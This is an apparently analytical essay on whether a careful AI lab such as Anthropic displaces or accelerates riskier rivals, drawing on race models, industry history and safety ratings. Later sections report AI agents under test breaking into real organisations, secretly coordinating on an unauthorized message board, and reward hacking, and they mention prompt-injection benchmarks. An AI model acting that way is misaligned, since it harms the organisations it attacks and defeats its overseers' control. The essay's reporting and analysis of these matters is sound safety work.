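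Anthropic began with more modest aims. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and began releasing it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A lab that follows others can win customers and staff from rivals without being the first to demonstrate new capabilities. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the claim that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier.

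Whatever the leaders promised, moving from third place to the front weakens a lab's claim that others would have done the same work. A lab in third place can plausibly say that the two ahead of it would have reached each capability anyway, because they already had, but a lab in front cannot say this about its newest model. Another lab will probably match that model later, and the leading lab has accelerated progress by the length of that delay. If Karpf is right that Anthropic is now winning, it has more control over how the most capable systems turn out than it had in 2022, and more responsibility for how soon they exist.

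### Three baselines

All these estimates depend on what Anthropic is compared with, and "without Anthropic" can mean at least three different things. The entries in the last column are rough judgements.

| Baseline | What the rivals would have | d |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic never existed and its founders stayed at OpenAI | OpenAI would have a stronger research team, including many of the people most worried about safety | High for the founders' work, uncertain for money and customers |
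| Anthropic never existed and its founders left frontier AI | OpenAI would have lost them anyway, and nobody else would have gained them | Low for the founders' work, uncertain for money and customers |
| Anthropic stops today | Rivals could hire its staff, take over its chips and serve its customers | High for chips and customers within months, lower for new advances |

The first baseline is the most favourable to a high d. By Anthropic's account, several of its founders had helped to work out scaling laws, which predict how much better a model gets as it grows, and the same team had led the training of GPT-3. Had they stayed at OpenAI, they would presumably have continued such work there. But this baseline also makes the displaced rival safer, because that rival is an OpenAI in which the founders still had some influence, rather than OpenAI as it turned out after they left. A defender who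 cites the founders' talent to argue that their work would have happened anyway must also count their influence when judging how careless OpenAI would have been.

On the second baseline, the founders go into medicine, teaching or government. Amodei writes that he faced the "basic, haunting question" of whether to work in AI at all, so the possibility isn't absurd. It is unclear how much their absence would have changed. One machine-learning expert, who gave up capabilities work about ten years ago, said in an online debate that he found the effect of his own decision very hard to estimate. He had thought of several good ideas years early, but might have executed them badly. Another participant argued that breakthroughs often come from a handful of people pursuing something unpopular, so it would have made a huge difference if just those people had left the field. If scaling was such an idea,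 and Anthropic's founders were among those few, most of their later work may not have been replaceable either. The second participant's claim fits 2019 better than 2026, when every lab is looking for the same kinds of improvement.

These two baselines bear on whether founding Anthropic was a good idea, while the third bears on what it should do now. Stopping now would undo little of the acceleration Anthropic has already caused, because the money it has attracted into AI, the factories that money has helped pay for, and what competitors have learned from its products would all remain. Someone could therefore think Anthropic should never have been founded and still want it to continue.

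### If the leader stops

How long would a rival take to catch up? Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower advances in two ways. Its own research moves it forward at speed a, and each month it also closes a fraction δ of the gap, G, by picking up methods that the leader has developed:

follower's speed = a + δG

When the leader halts, the follower has less and less to copy and slows down as it gets closer. For constant a, it catches up after

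T = ln(1 + δG₀/a) / δ

months, where G₀ is the gap at the start. If about 80 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from copying, closing a six-month gap takes 12 months. Had the leader kept going, the follower would have reached the leader's original level in six. In this model, then, someone else does get there, but six months later than if the leader had carried on.

The 12-month catch-up time is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, as is the six-month lag. Gan takes both figures as given and calculates how much copying would make them consistent. The fuller version of the calculation, in which research speeds up over time, gives 81 per cent. The project put the lead at four to eight months, and if the catch-up time stays at 12 months, the simple formula gives anything from 94 to 58 per cent across that range.

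Gan's model is also about countries, so it is a better test of Amodei's worry about authoritarian powers than of Anthropic's worry about other companies. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. OpenAI may not be behind at all. Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that everyone else will struggle to reach them. If so, OpenAI would take the lead as soon as Anthropic stopped, and rivals further back could keep learning from OpenAI. Neither the slowing of the follower nor the 12 months would apply.

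A leader can also slow down without stopping. In Gan's main example, it stays ahead by giving capability research just under 1 per cent of its computing power, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. This works because the follower's research, at the same level of capability, runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's full pace. The required share is 50 per cent multiplied by the square of that ratio. Against a rival that could manage half the leader's pace, the share would be 12.5 per cent. Against an equal it would be the full 50 per cent, so the leader could not slow down at all.

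A leader can also be overtaken and still finish first. In one of Gan's cases, the leader waits for 36 months while the follower carries on and passes it. The leader then restarts and finishes the takeoff first, in month 39.6, because its computing power doubled every six months while it waited. A country might manage such a wait, but a company that stopped improving its products for three years would have trouble paying for the computers.

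The model gives some support to a temporary pause by the leader alone. When both countries race, the probability of catastrophe is 80 per cent. It falls to 29 per cent if the leader pauses for a year to do safety research, and to 27 per cent if both pause. A lone pause is therefore nearly as effective as a joint one, contrary to what Anthropic fears. But Gan assumes here that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country completes the takeoff. Without that assumption, the probability after a two-year joint pause rises from 7 per cent to 79 per cent, because the less careful follower still has to go through its own takeoff. Some slower forms of restraint also increase the danger to the world in the model. A monthly limit on risk makes the leader safer, but it slows the leader late in the takeoff and lets the follower catch up when AI is already very capable.

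Anthropic's warning holds for a permanent stop, or for a long pause when a rival is close behind. It is a much weaker objection to a pause by a lab with a clear lead, because that lab could resume before anyone overtook it.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

The displacement argument is also an old kind of excuse. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined such excuses in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), and his examples include scientists who work on chemical and biological weapons. Two years earlier, Bernard Williams had described George, a chemist who needs work and can get a job developing these weapons, which he opposes. If George turns the job down, it will go to someone without his scruples, who will pursue the research harder.

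By taking the job, George would displace a less careful rival. Williams thought that anyone who tells George he obviously ought to take it, because the outcome is better, has ignored his integrity and the special responsibility people have for what they do themselves. Glover gave more weight to outcomes. He was wary of a principle he drew from Solzhenitsyn, that lies may come into the world but not through me, when following it helps nobody. But he also wanted people who use the excuse that someone else would do it anyway to count the side effects, such as the influence a refusal may have on others.

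The laboratory in Williams's story has one vacancy, so George's d is 1. The founders of an AI lab create new vacancies. They also attract investors, train staff and give rivals a reason to hurry, and these side effects are far larger than George's. An excuse that might be good enough for George is therefore not automatically good enough for them, or for an engineer who takes a post that the lab would otherwise have left empty.

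One opponent of Anthropic put the moral objection more bluntly, arguing online that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you may not murder him yourself in a way that is slightly less likely to succeed. A defender of the lab's strategy instead compared it to a surgeon, who may perform a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. The critic answered that surgeons need the patient's consent and that nobody has asked the public. He was somewhat more willing to tolerate a lab that continued its work while loudly saying that its whole industry should be shut down and lobbying hard for this.

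The surgeon is the better comparison if the danger exists with or without the lab, because then the lab can lower the total risk even while adding some of its own. But the objection about consent still applies, and a better estimate of displacement would not answer it because it doesn't depend on d.

Another problem is that several labs can use the excuse at once. Suppose three companies would each stop if the other two did. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve little, so all three carry on. Each company's excuse is true because the other two are acting on it. A participant in the same debate guessed that if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, AGI would come five to ten years later, since other developers mostly follow their lead. His example was OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before answering. He said many people had been experimenting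 with the idea, but companies invested heavily in it only after OpenAI had shown that it worked.

The guess may be too high for 2026, but even a one-year delay would mean the three together are much less replaceable than any one of them. Conditional promises are the natural solution, and Anthropic's scaling policy contains some that apply when the company can be confident that other relevant developers are following the same safety recommendations.

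## How rival labs respond to another competitor

Suppose three companies are equally likely to build the first dangerous AI system, and each would run an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe if it did. If a careful lab that would run only a 5 per cent risk replaces one of them, the overall risk falls to 7 per cent. But if the other two cut their testing to keep up with the newcomer, and their risk rises to 9.5 per cent each, the overall risk returns to 8 per cent, cancelling the benefit of the displacement.

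These figures are invented, but they illustrate the race effect. Rivals may also respond by working faster, which adds to the harm from acceleration, or by becoming more careful, which adds to the benefit of displacement.

### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, calculated how much caution competing teams would keep if each wanted to build the first AI. Their model works as follows:

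1. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of caution s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' caution makes no difference.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward that team. At an enmity of 1, a team considers losing to another team as bad as a disaster. When the parameter μ is high, skill matters much more than skimping on safety.

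Take the case in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its caution by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing to an equally cautious rival, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is a higher chance of disaster if the team would have won anyway, and since each team wins one time in n, this comes to ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

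s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. Extra teams make everyone less careful because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by being reckless.

If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take more risks to make up for their weakness. If every team's capability is public, the leader's caution depends on its lead over the runner-up. It can afford complete safety with a long lead, but extra teams tend to shorten the lead. With an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

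| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 6, two teams | μ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

Adding teams increases the danger in nearly every case. The exception is a race in which capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In such a race, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team seldom beats four others. This exception does little to support the case for a new lab, because at this level of enmity five teams become safer than two only once the risk has fallen to about 5 per cent.

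All the teams in the model have the same attitude to risk, so it doesn't include a careful lab. But it is easy to add one that always chooses complete safety. With μ and e both at 1, and nobody knowing any team's capability, the results are:

| Competitors | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| One ordinary team | 0% |
| One ordinary team and the careful lab | 12% |
| Two ordinary teams | 50% |
| Two ordinary teams and the careful lab | 50% |
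| Three ordinary teams | 67% |

If the careful lab replaces one of two ordinary teams, the risk falls from 50 to 12 per cent. If it joins a team that had no competition, the risk rises from zero to 12 per cent, because that team now has to race. If it joins two teams that are already racing, the risk barely changes. Its caution slows it down, so it wins less than 4 per cent of the time, and the other two teams become very slightly more reckless. The benefit in this model therefore comes almost entirely from displacing a rival.

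### What later models change

In the 2013 model, the slightest advantage wins the race. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft, adds chance and lets the loser's system do harm too. Cutting corners then helps a competitor less, and public knowledge of capabilities is often safer than secrecy, because competitors who see a wide gap stop trying so hard. Those who find they are close still race. By this reasoning, a new lab just behind the leader provokes more recklessness than one far back. If losers can also cause disasters, the danger is greater, partly because the weaker competitors take the most risks.

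*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) holds the industry's total resources fixed and divides them among more firms. A new firm's money and chips therefore all come from rivals, a displacement rate of 1 for resources. The risk still rises because each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Showing that a lab took all its resources from competitors is therefore not enough to show that it did no harm.

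In their model, once the market passes a certain size, firms also keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an account from her public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so the firm may as well try to win.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes instead that each new lab brings its own computing power and takes none from the others. Labs compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins them all. As the number of labs grows, each lab's speed accounts for less of the total danger, and each lab has more rivals to win the prize from.

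| Labs | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The 75 per cent and 18 months again come from the AI Futures Project's example, and Gan chose the strength of competition so that three labs would spend half their computing power on research. The direction of the effect is therefore more informative than its size, but even the direction depends partly on how he counts hazard. In the table, the hazard at a given research share does not depend on the number of labs. If every lab instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, labs may slow down as their number grows, though total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

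A careful lab might make its rivals slow down too. UChicago Harris reports that in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, competitors become more cautious when a lab credibly promises caution. Gan finds a weaker response. When one of three labs cuts capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs.

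Milder restraint by one lab can make its rivals speed up. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each lab would keep without winning it, where N is the number of labs. That multiple is 3 for three labs and 8 for four, so mild restraint is more likely to make rivals speed up when there are more labs.

Rival labs' responses depend heavily on what they can see each other doing. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both favoured slowing down if everyone else did. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use a two-firm model to study what prevents this. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, both stop by a definite point. They may race until disaster if the news arrives too slowly, and they always do if they trust each other too little. In a later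 model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that mutual restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities before releasing them.

Competition can also delay a technology. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that firms may wait to learn from a rival's experiments, although a large first-mover advantage can cause a race to deploy. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of human players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Going by its title, falling behind led players to choose unsafe development. If companies behave the same way, a new lab does the most damage when it overtakes a rival.

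### ChatGPT in 2022

The example most often used against Anthropic is the first version of Claude, which Anthropic was still keeping for safety research when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In February 2023, the *New York Times* reported that some OpenAI executives had worried that rivals would upstage them with their own chatbots. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel gave a more specific account in *The Atlantic* a year after the launch. They reported that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI, and that in November 2022 OpenAI's leaders had told staff to launch a chatbot within weeks.

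The launch date and Anthropic's decision to hold back are documented. The evidence for the motive comes from unnamed insiders, though the two publications' accounts roughly agree. How long OpenAI would have waited without Anthropic can only be inferred. OpenAI had other reasons to hurry, since it was already preparing GPT-4 and Google also had chatbots.

Christiano and his critic estimate that ChatGPT sped up powerful AI by between one and sixteen weeks. If fear of Anthropic was half the reason for the launch, it accounts for between half a week and eight weeks of that. One-half is an arbitrary share, but even eight weeks is small compared with the years by which some critics think Anthropic's founders sped up AI.

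Anthropic held back its chatbot, but OpenAI hurried anyway. People at OpenAI had apparently heard that a rival had a chatbot, but they could not know how long it would stay unreleased. A lab that privately holds back a product can therefore make rivals hurry about as much as one that is about to launch.

### Claude 3 and the frontier

According to one participant in an online discussion, Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, thought the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. When the participant raised this with several employees, some replied that it had never been a commitment, though it had perhaps been a working priority a couple of years earlier.

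In April 2023, *TechCrunch* reported that Anthropic had told investors in a presentation that it planned to build a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available. Anthropic also predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. It released Claude 3 in March 2024 and published test results that put the largest version ahead of GPT-4.

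The investor presentation and the test results are on record, but no public document contains the promise that Anthropic supposedly broke. The accounts of what Moskovitz believed and how the employees answered are second-hand. Even a critic who thinks Anthropic should never have existed concedes that its early releases were not major advances on the state of the art, and that one could argue it kept to its original position.

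There is also little evidence that Claude 3 made other labs hurry. OpenAI released GPT-4o two months later, but it would have released a new model in 2024 anyway. The damage to trust may matter more. In *Racing to Ruin*, whether rivals can stop together depends on how much they trust each other, and people who feel misled about one informal limit have reason to doubt the next one.

### Coding products in 2025 and 2026

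Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software from a programmer's command line, as a preview in February 2025. OpenAI released a similar agent, Codex CLI, in April, and Google released Gemini CLI in June. The similarity suggests that OpenAI and Google copied at least the form of the product. But the order of release cannot show that Anthropic started the competition, because OpenAI had trained models to write code since 2021 and several companies were building coding agents by 2024.

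The evidence about motive is better for 2026. In March the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had told staff to drop side projects and concentrate on coding and business customers, and had described Anthropic's success as a wake-up call. If the report is accurate, at least one rival changed its plans because of Anthropic. OpenAI may only have moved people between products, without spending more in total or testing less. But a shift to coding is still worrying, because AI that writes software well also speeds up AI research.

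OpenAI once promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. It made this promise in its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), out of concern that the late stage of AGI development could become a competitive race without time for adequate precautions. If OpenAI kept this promise, a careful lab near the front would make the race less intense. So far, OpenAI has responded to Anthropic's success by competing more.

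### When rivals copy safety practice

Anthropic has long hoped for a "race to the top", in which labs compete to be safer, and there are some signs of one. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

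The timing is consistent with rivals having copied Anthropic, but the British government had also asked leading companies to describe such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023. Anthropic had been promoting the idea to British and American officials, so it may also deserve some credit for that request. Without Anthropic, rivals would probably still have published something, but later or in a different form. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is limited evidence of how well these work in the long run. It also warns that companies that delay a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors.

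Some critics think the copying did harm. They argue that voluntary policies gave companies something to show governments in place of binding rules, and that Anthropic helped set a low standard. This is hard to test, because nobody knows what laws would otherwise have passed.

The clearest case of a rival following Anthropic's example came in September 2026. In an essay on pacing the frontier, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman answered him in public and pledged that OpenAI would do the same, so there is hardly any doubt about the cause. Fudenberg and Koh note that Hassabis and Elon Musk also voiced support for slowing down, while critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

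A pledge to admit evaluators doesn't slow anybody down by itself, but if the evaluators can report what they find, rivals will learn sooner about capabilities that a lab has not released. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this earlier knowledge makes mutual restraint easier. OpenAI's hurry in 2022 seems to have begun with a rumour, so better information might have helped then too.

Safer methods can also lead labs to go faster. In one of Gan's calculations, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would lower the risk from 75 to 63 per cent if labs kept to their old speed. Instead, they put more computing power into capability research and the risk falls only to 66 per cent, so about a quarter of the improvement is lost. Sharing safety practice still helps in this model, but less than it would if the labs also agreed on a speed.

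### The charge against Anthropic's founders

A 2025 online critique calls Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists". It argues that they shortened timelines so much, first by scaling up GPT at OpenAI and then by starting a competitor, that nothing else they did could compensate.

The case begins before Anthropic existed, when Amodei and several of his later co-founders worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Most of the founding team also co-wrote the January 2020 paper on scaling laws. By the critic's count, OpenAI increased the data for its models a hundredfold, their size a thousandfold and their computing power ten-thousandfold over about three years. The critic asks why people who wanted more time for safety would publish the method.

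The critic disputes the defence that somebody else would have done it. Google invented the transformer, the design behind large language models, but its executives were unwilling to invest heavily in these models even after GPT-3. They changed course only when ChatGPT appeared. Without GPT-2, Microsoft might not have invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which might then have lacked the computing power for GPT-3. The critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and says that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles.

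Other companies were closer to OpenAI than this account suggests. Google published an 11-billion-parameter language model called T5 in October 2019, and Microsoft announced a 17-billion-parameter model in February 2020, months before GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But both came after GPT-2, so they may have been responses to OpenAI. If Google's executives ignored GPT-3 and reacted only to ChatGPT, they were reacting to a product that OpenAI launched nearly two years after Anthropic's founders had left. The founders' earlier work made ChatGPT possible, but they didn't decide to release it.

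For the years after 2021, the critic cites the investor presentation, features that ChatGPT lacked, and agents that write code and operate computers, a kind of system that safety researchers a decade earlier would have warned against building. The critic grants that Anthropic has been less reckless than OpenAI in its releases, but still considers it reckless.

Commenters disagreed with both the facts and the reasoning. An employee who had joined Anthropic in 2021 wrote that many of the factual claims were wrong and that Hao, whose book supplied much of the history, was not a reliable source on the company. He said he would have resigned years earlier if he had accepted the critique's picture. He wrote that he had no time or energy for a more detailed response, so outsiders have little in his reply that they can check. (Hao is also one of the two reporters behind the *Atlantic* account of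 ChatGPT's launch.)

An early investor disputed the claim that safety-minded funders had made Anthropic possible. He wrote that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that ordinary venture capital would probably have funded Anthropic from the start without them. He thought investors known for caring about safety might have helped it recruit at first, but he wasn't sure. This is a reasonable defence of the investors but a weaker one of the founders, because he concedes that the company would have existed and competed anyway.

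Another commenter thought the critic cared far too much about timelines. The commenter argued that if people who worry about AI refuse to work on capabilities, the main effect is to leave the work to people who worry less, and any slowdown is a smaller side effect. The commenter asked how much extra time would make that worthwhile.

The critic answers that when people worried about AI work at frontier labs, everyone else finds it harder to object. If outright accelerationists at a company such as Meta had built GPT, the critic argues, safety advocates would at least have had a clear position. Instead, they recommended jobs at Anthropic and invested in it, and found it difficult to oppose work by people they trusted.

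## How large the safety advantage is, and whether it lasts

The benefit of displacing a rival is proportional to the lab's safety advantage, which is the difference in risk between the lab and its rival when both are in the same position. To measure it, someone would have to give Anthropic and OpenAI the same model, the same lead over competitors and the same need for money, many times over, and see how often each company's decisions ended in catastrophe. Nobody can do this, so people instead compare the companies' written policies, published tests, safety staff and spending, and incidents.

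All of these can mislead. A lab can write an excellent policy and drop it under pressure, or test a model thoroughly and release it anyway. Staff numbers show effort, but a lab with more dangerous models needs more of it. In November Amodei said Anthropic had moved dozens of employees to safety, safeguards and alignment, and announced a further wave of more than 100, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. Nobody outside the company can tell whether that is enough. A company in fifth place also has fewer temptations than the leader, so its conduct there is a poor guide to how it would behave in the lead.

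### The grades

The best-known comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against absolute standards in the domains they knew, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the domain scores, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0.

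| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

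The other four companies, three Chinese and one French, scored between 0.33 and 0.88. Anthropic came first, but with only a C+. Its lead over OpenAI is 0.38, about the distance from a C+ to a B-. (The institute prints both a C and a C+ for OpenAI, whose score falls almost exactly on the boundary.)

Most of that lead comes from governance, current harms and information sharing. The companies received the same letter grade in the two domains most closely related to catastrophic risk, risk assessment and existential safety. In risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities, the reviewers put OpenAI slightly ahead because it tested for more kinds of danger and used a wider range of outside testers. Existential safety covers a company's plan for controlling very advanced AI, its monitoring of its own systems and its safety research. The reviewers called the whole industry's efforts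 in that domain "entirely inadequate".

Companies also earn higher grades for being open. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose and that it had to assume their official reports were truthful. It could not assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely publish this information. It also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 0.38 difference is larger than the usual disagreement among the seven reviewers.

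The size of the advantage depends heavily on whom the lab displaces. Anthropic's lead is 0.65 grade points over Google DeepMind and 2.01 over xAI. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 60 per cent of the work Anthropic takes from rivals would have gone to OpenAI, 30 per cent to Google DeepMind and 10 per cent to xAI. The average lead is then about 0.62, and nearly a third of it comes from xAI's 10 per cent. Grade points can't be read as percentage points of risk, but a defender of the displacement argument who assumes the rival is reckless still has to argue that the work would have gone to a company like xAI, when OpenAI is the more likely candidate.

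The rivals also earned their grades in a field that includes Anthropic. Without Anthropic, OpenAI might have scored lower, because it would not have had Anthropic's safety practices to copy, or higher, if Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI.

### The same tests for every model

Tests that give different companies' models the same tasks compare them under more equal conditions. On 1 December Gray Swan, a safety start-up, launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an AI gets a good score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were at 4.1 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 per cent.

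Another benchmark measures resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the AI reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which had the best result, and 94.3 per cent of the time against an open model from Nvidia. Anthropic's models were close behind Google's.

Anthropic is near the top on both benchmarks but first on neither. A customer who switches from Claude to Grok gets a model that cheats about twelve times as often, while one who switches to Astra gets a model that cheats less. The index also shows that Anthropic has a large advantage over weak rivals, but it shows a small advantage over OpenAI where this benchmark shows a negative one. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but its chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024,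 so it would be good for someone else to repeat the tests. The tests also measure how a finished model behaves, which is only part of how a lab affects the risk of catastrophe.

### The incidents of 2026

The index covers evidence only up to a few weeks before the worst incidents came to light. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been using an unauthorized message board to communicate, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to learn how the scoring worked.

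On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. In runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. Tahiti Infos reports that since July Google and Meta have also disclosed cases in which models under test did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden, so far without significant consequences.

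Someone who counts the organisations attacked will conclude that Anthropic is worse, and someone who counts the agents involved will conclude that OpenAI is. Neither count is a fair ranking, because the number of reported incidents depends on how many chances the models had and how hard the company looked, as well as on how safe the models are. In this invented case, the safer lab reports three times as many incidents:

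| | Safer lab | Less safe lab |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs with access to outside systems | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Incidents per 1,000 runs | 1 | 3 |
| Share of incidents that the lab notices and reports | 90% | 50% |
| Reported incidents | 9 | 3 |

The British figure has the same weakness. If Mythos 5 had made 850 of 950 runs, its 17 of the 19 cases would match its share of the runs, and every model would have misbehaved in 2 per cent of its runs. If all the models had made the same number of runs, Mythos 5 would look much worse than the others. Even then, a model too weak to break into anything would have a clean record however it tended to behave, so a fair comparison needs models of similar ability as well as equal numbers of runs.

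The incidents are evidence against a large advantage in containing agents. Anthropic and OpenAI both let agents reach real targets during tests, and neither dealt with it promptly. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and Anthropic disclosed the earliest of its breaches months after it happened. Nothing in the public record of that summer shows that Anthropic is much better than OpenAI at containing its agents.

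### What investors and the frontier do to a careful lab

A safety advantage that exists today has to last until AI becomes dangerous. Some critics expect it to disappear under financial pressure. Each generation of models needs more computing power than the last, and only technology giants and very large investors can pay for it. They could fund a less scrupulous lab instead, so a careful lab has to convince them that it will sell what it builds. On this view, any lab that stays at the frontier ends up acting like a profit-maximising company, whatever its founders believe. A 2024 version of the argument included a prediction that labs would discard their safety policies once these became inconvenient.

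The critics' main example is OpenAI. Its nonprofit board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to him and his staff, and he returned within days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power.

Anthropic is under similar pressure. Leicht, in *Anthropic Against Itself*, assumes that the company has to stay at the frontier because its credibility and its place in policy debates depend on it. Anthropic raised $65 billion in 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Its value reached $2 trillion on the first day and had fallen to around $1.3 trillion by the end of the month, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Investors who bought at the peak had by then lost about a third of their money, and are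 unlikely to welcome a long delay to the next product.

But the argument goes too far if it means that all labs become alike. Anthropic and xAI both depend on investors, yet they are two full grades apart on the index. Much safety work also pays for itself, since customers want software that follows instructions and doesn't leak their data. Profit and safety conflict mainly when safety means not selling something, so the advantage should shrink first in those cases.

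Anthropic's record here is mixed. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. The institute also reports that Anthropic, like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had gradually abandoned an earlier ban on military uses, and that the institute's reviewers criticised the military work Anthropic still does. Mowshowitz similarly judges that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

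Formal governance could protect the advantage. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors and exists to keep the company to its mission. In a detailed 2025 critique, one critic argued that the trust may be too weak to do this. Anthropic's agreement with its investors isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the trust's directors could dismiss the chief executive. The critic found no visible record of concern about catastrophic risk for at least one of those directors. People familiar with the leadership's thinking also told the critic that the company's written commitments had little to do with its actual decisions. This would be the most damaging point if true, but it rests on anonymous sources. Writing about possible investment from Gulf states, Amodei conceded that investors can gain some soft power if they might invest more later. He thought Anthropic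 should accept the money it could get without conditions and hold firm if the investors asked for more in return.

In April 2026 Anthropic strengthened the trust a little by letting it request an outside review of the company's risk assessments and requiring its approval of the reviewers. But after consulting the trust, Anthropic still needs only its board's approval to change its safety policy.

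### Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

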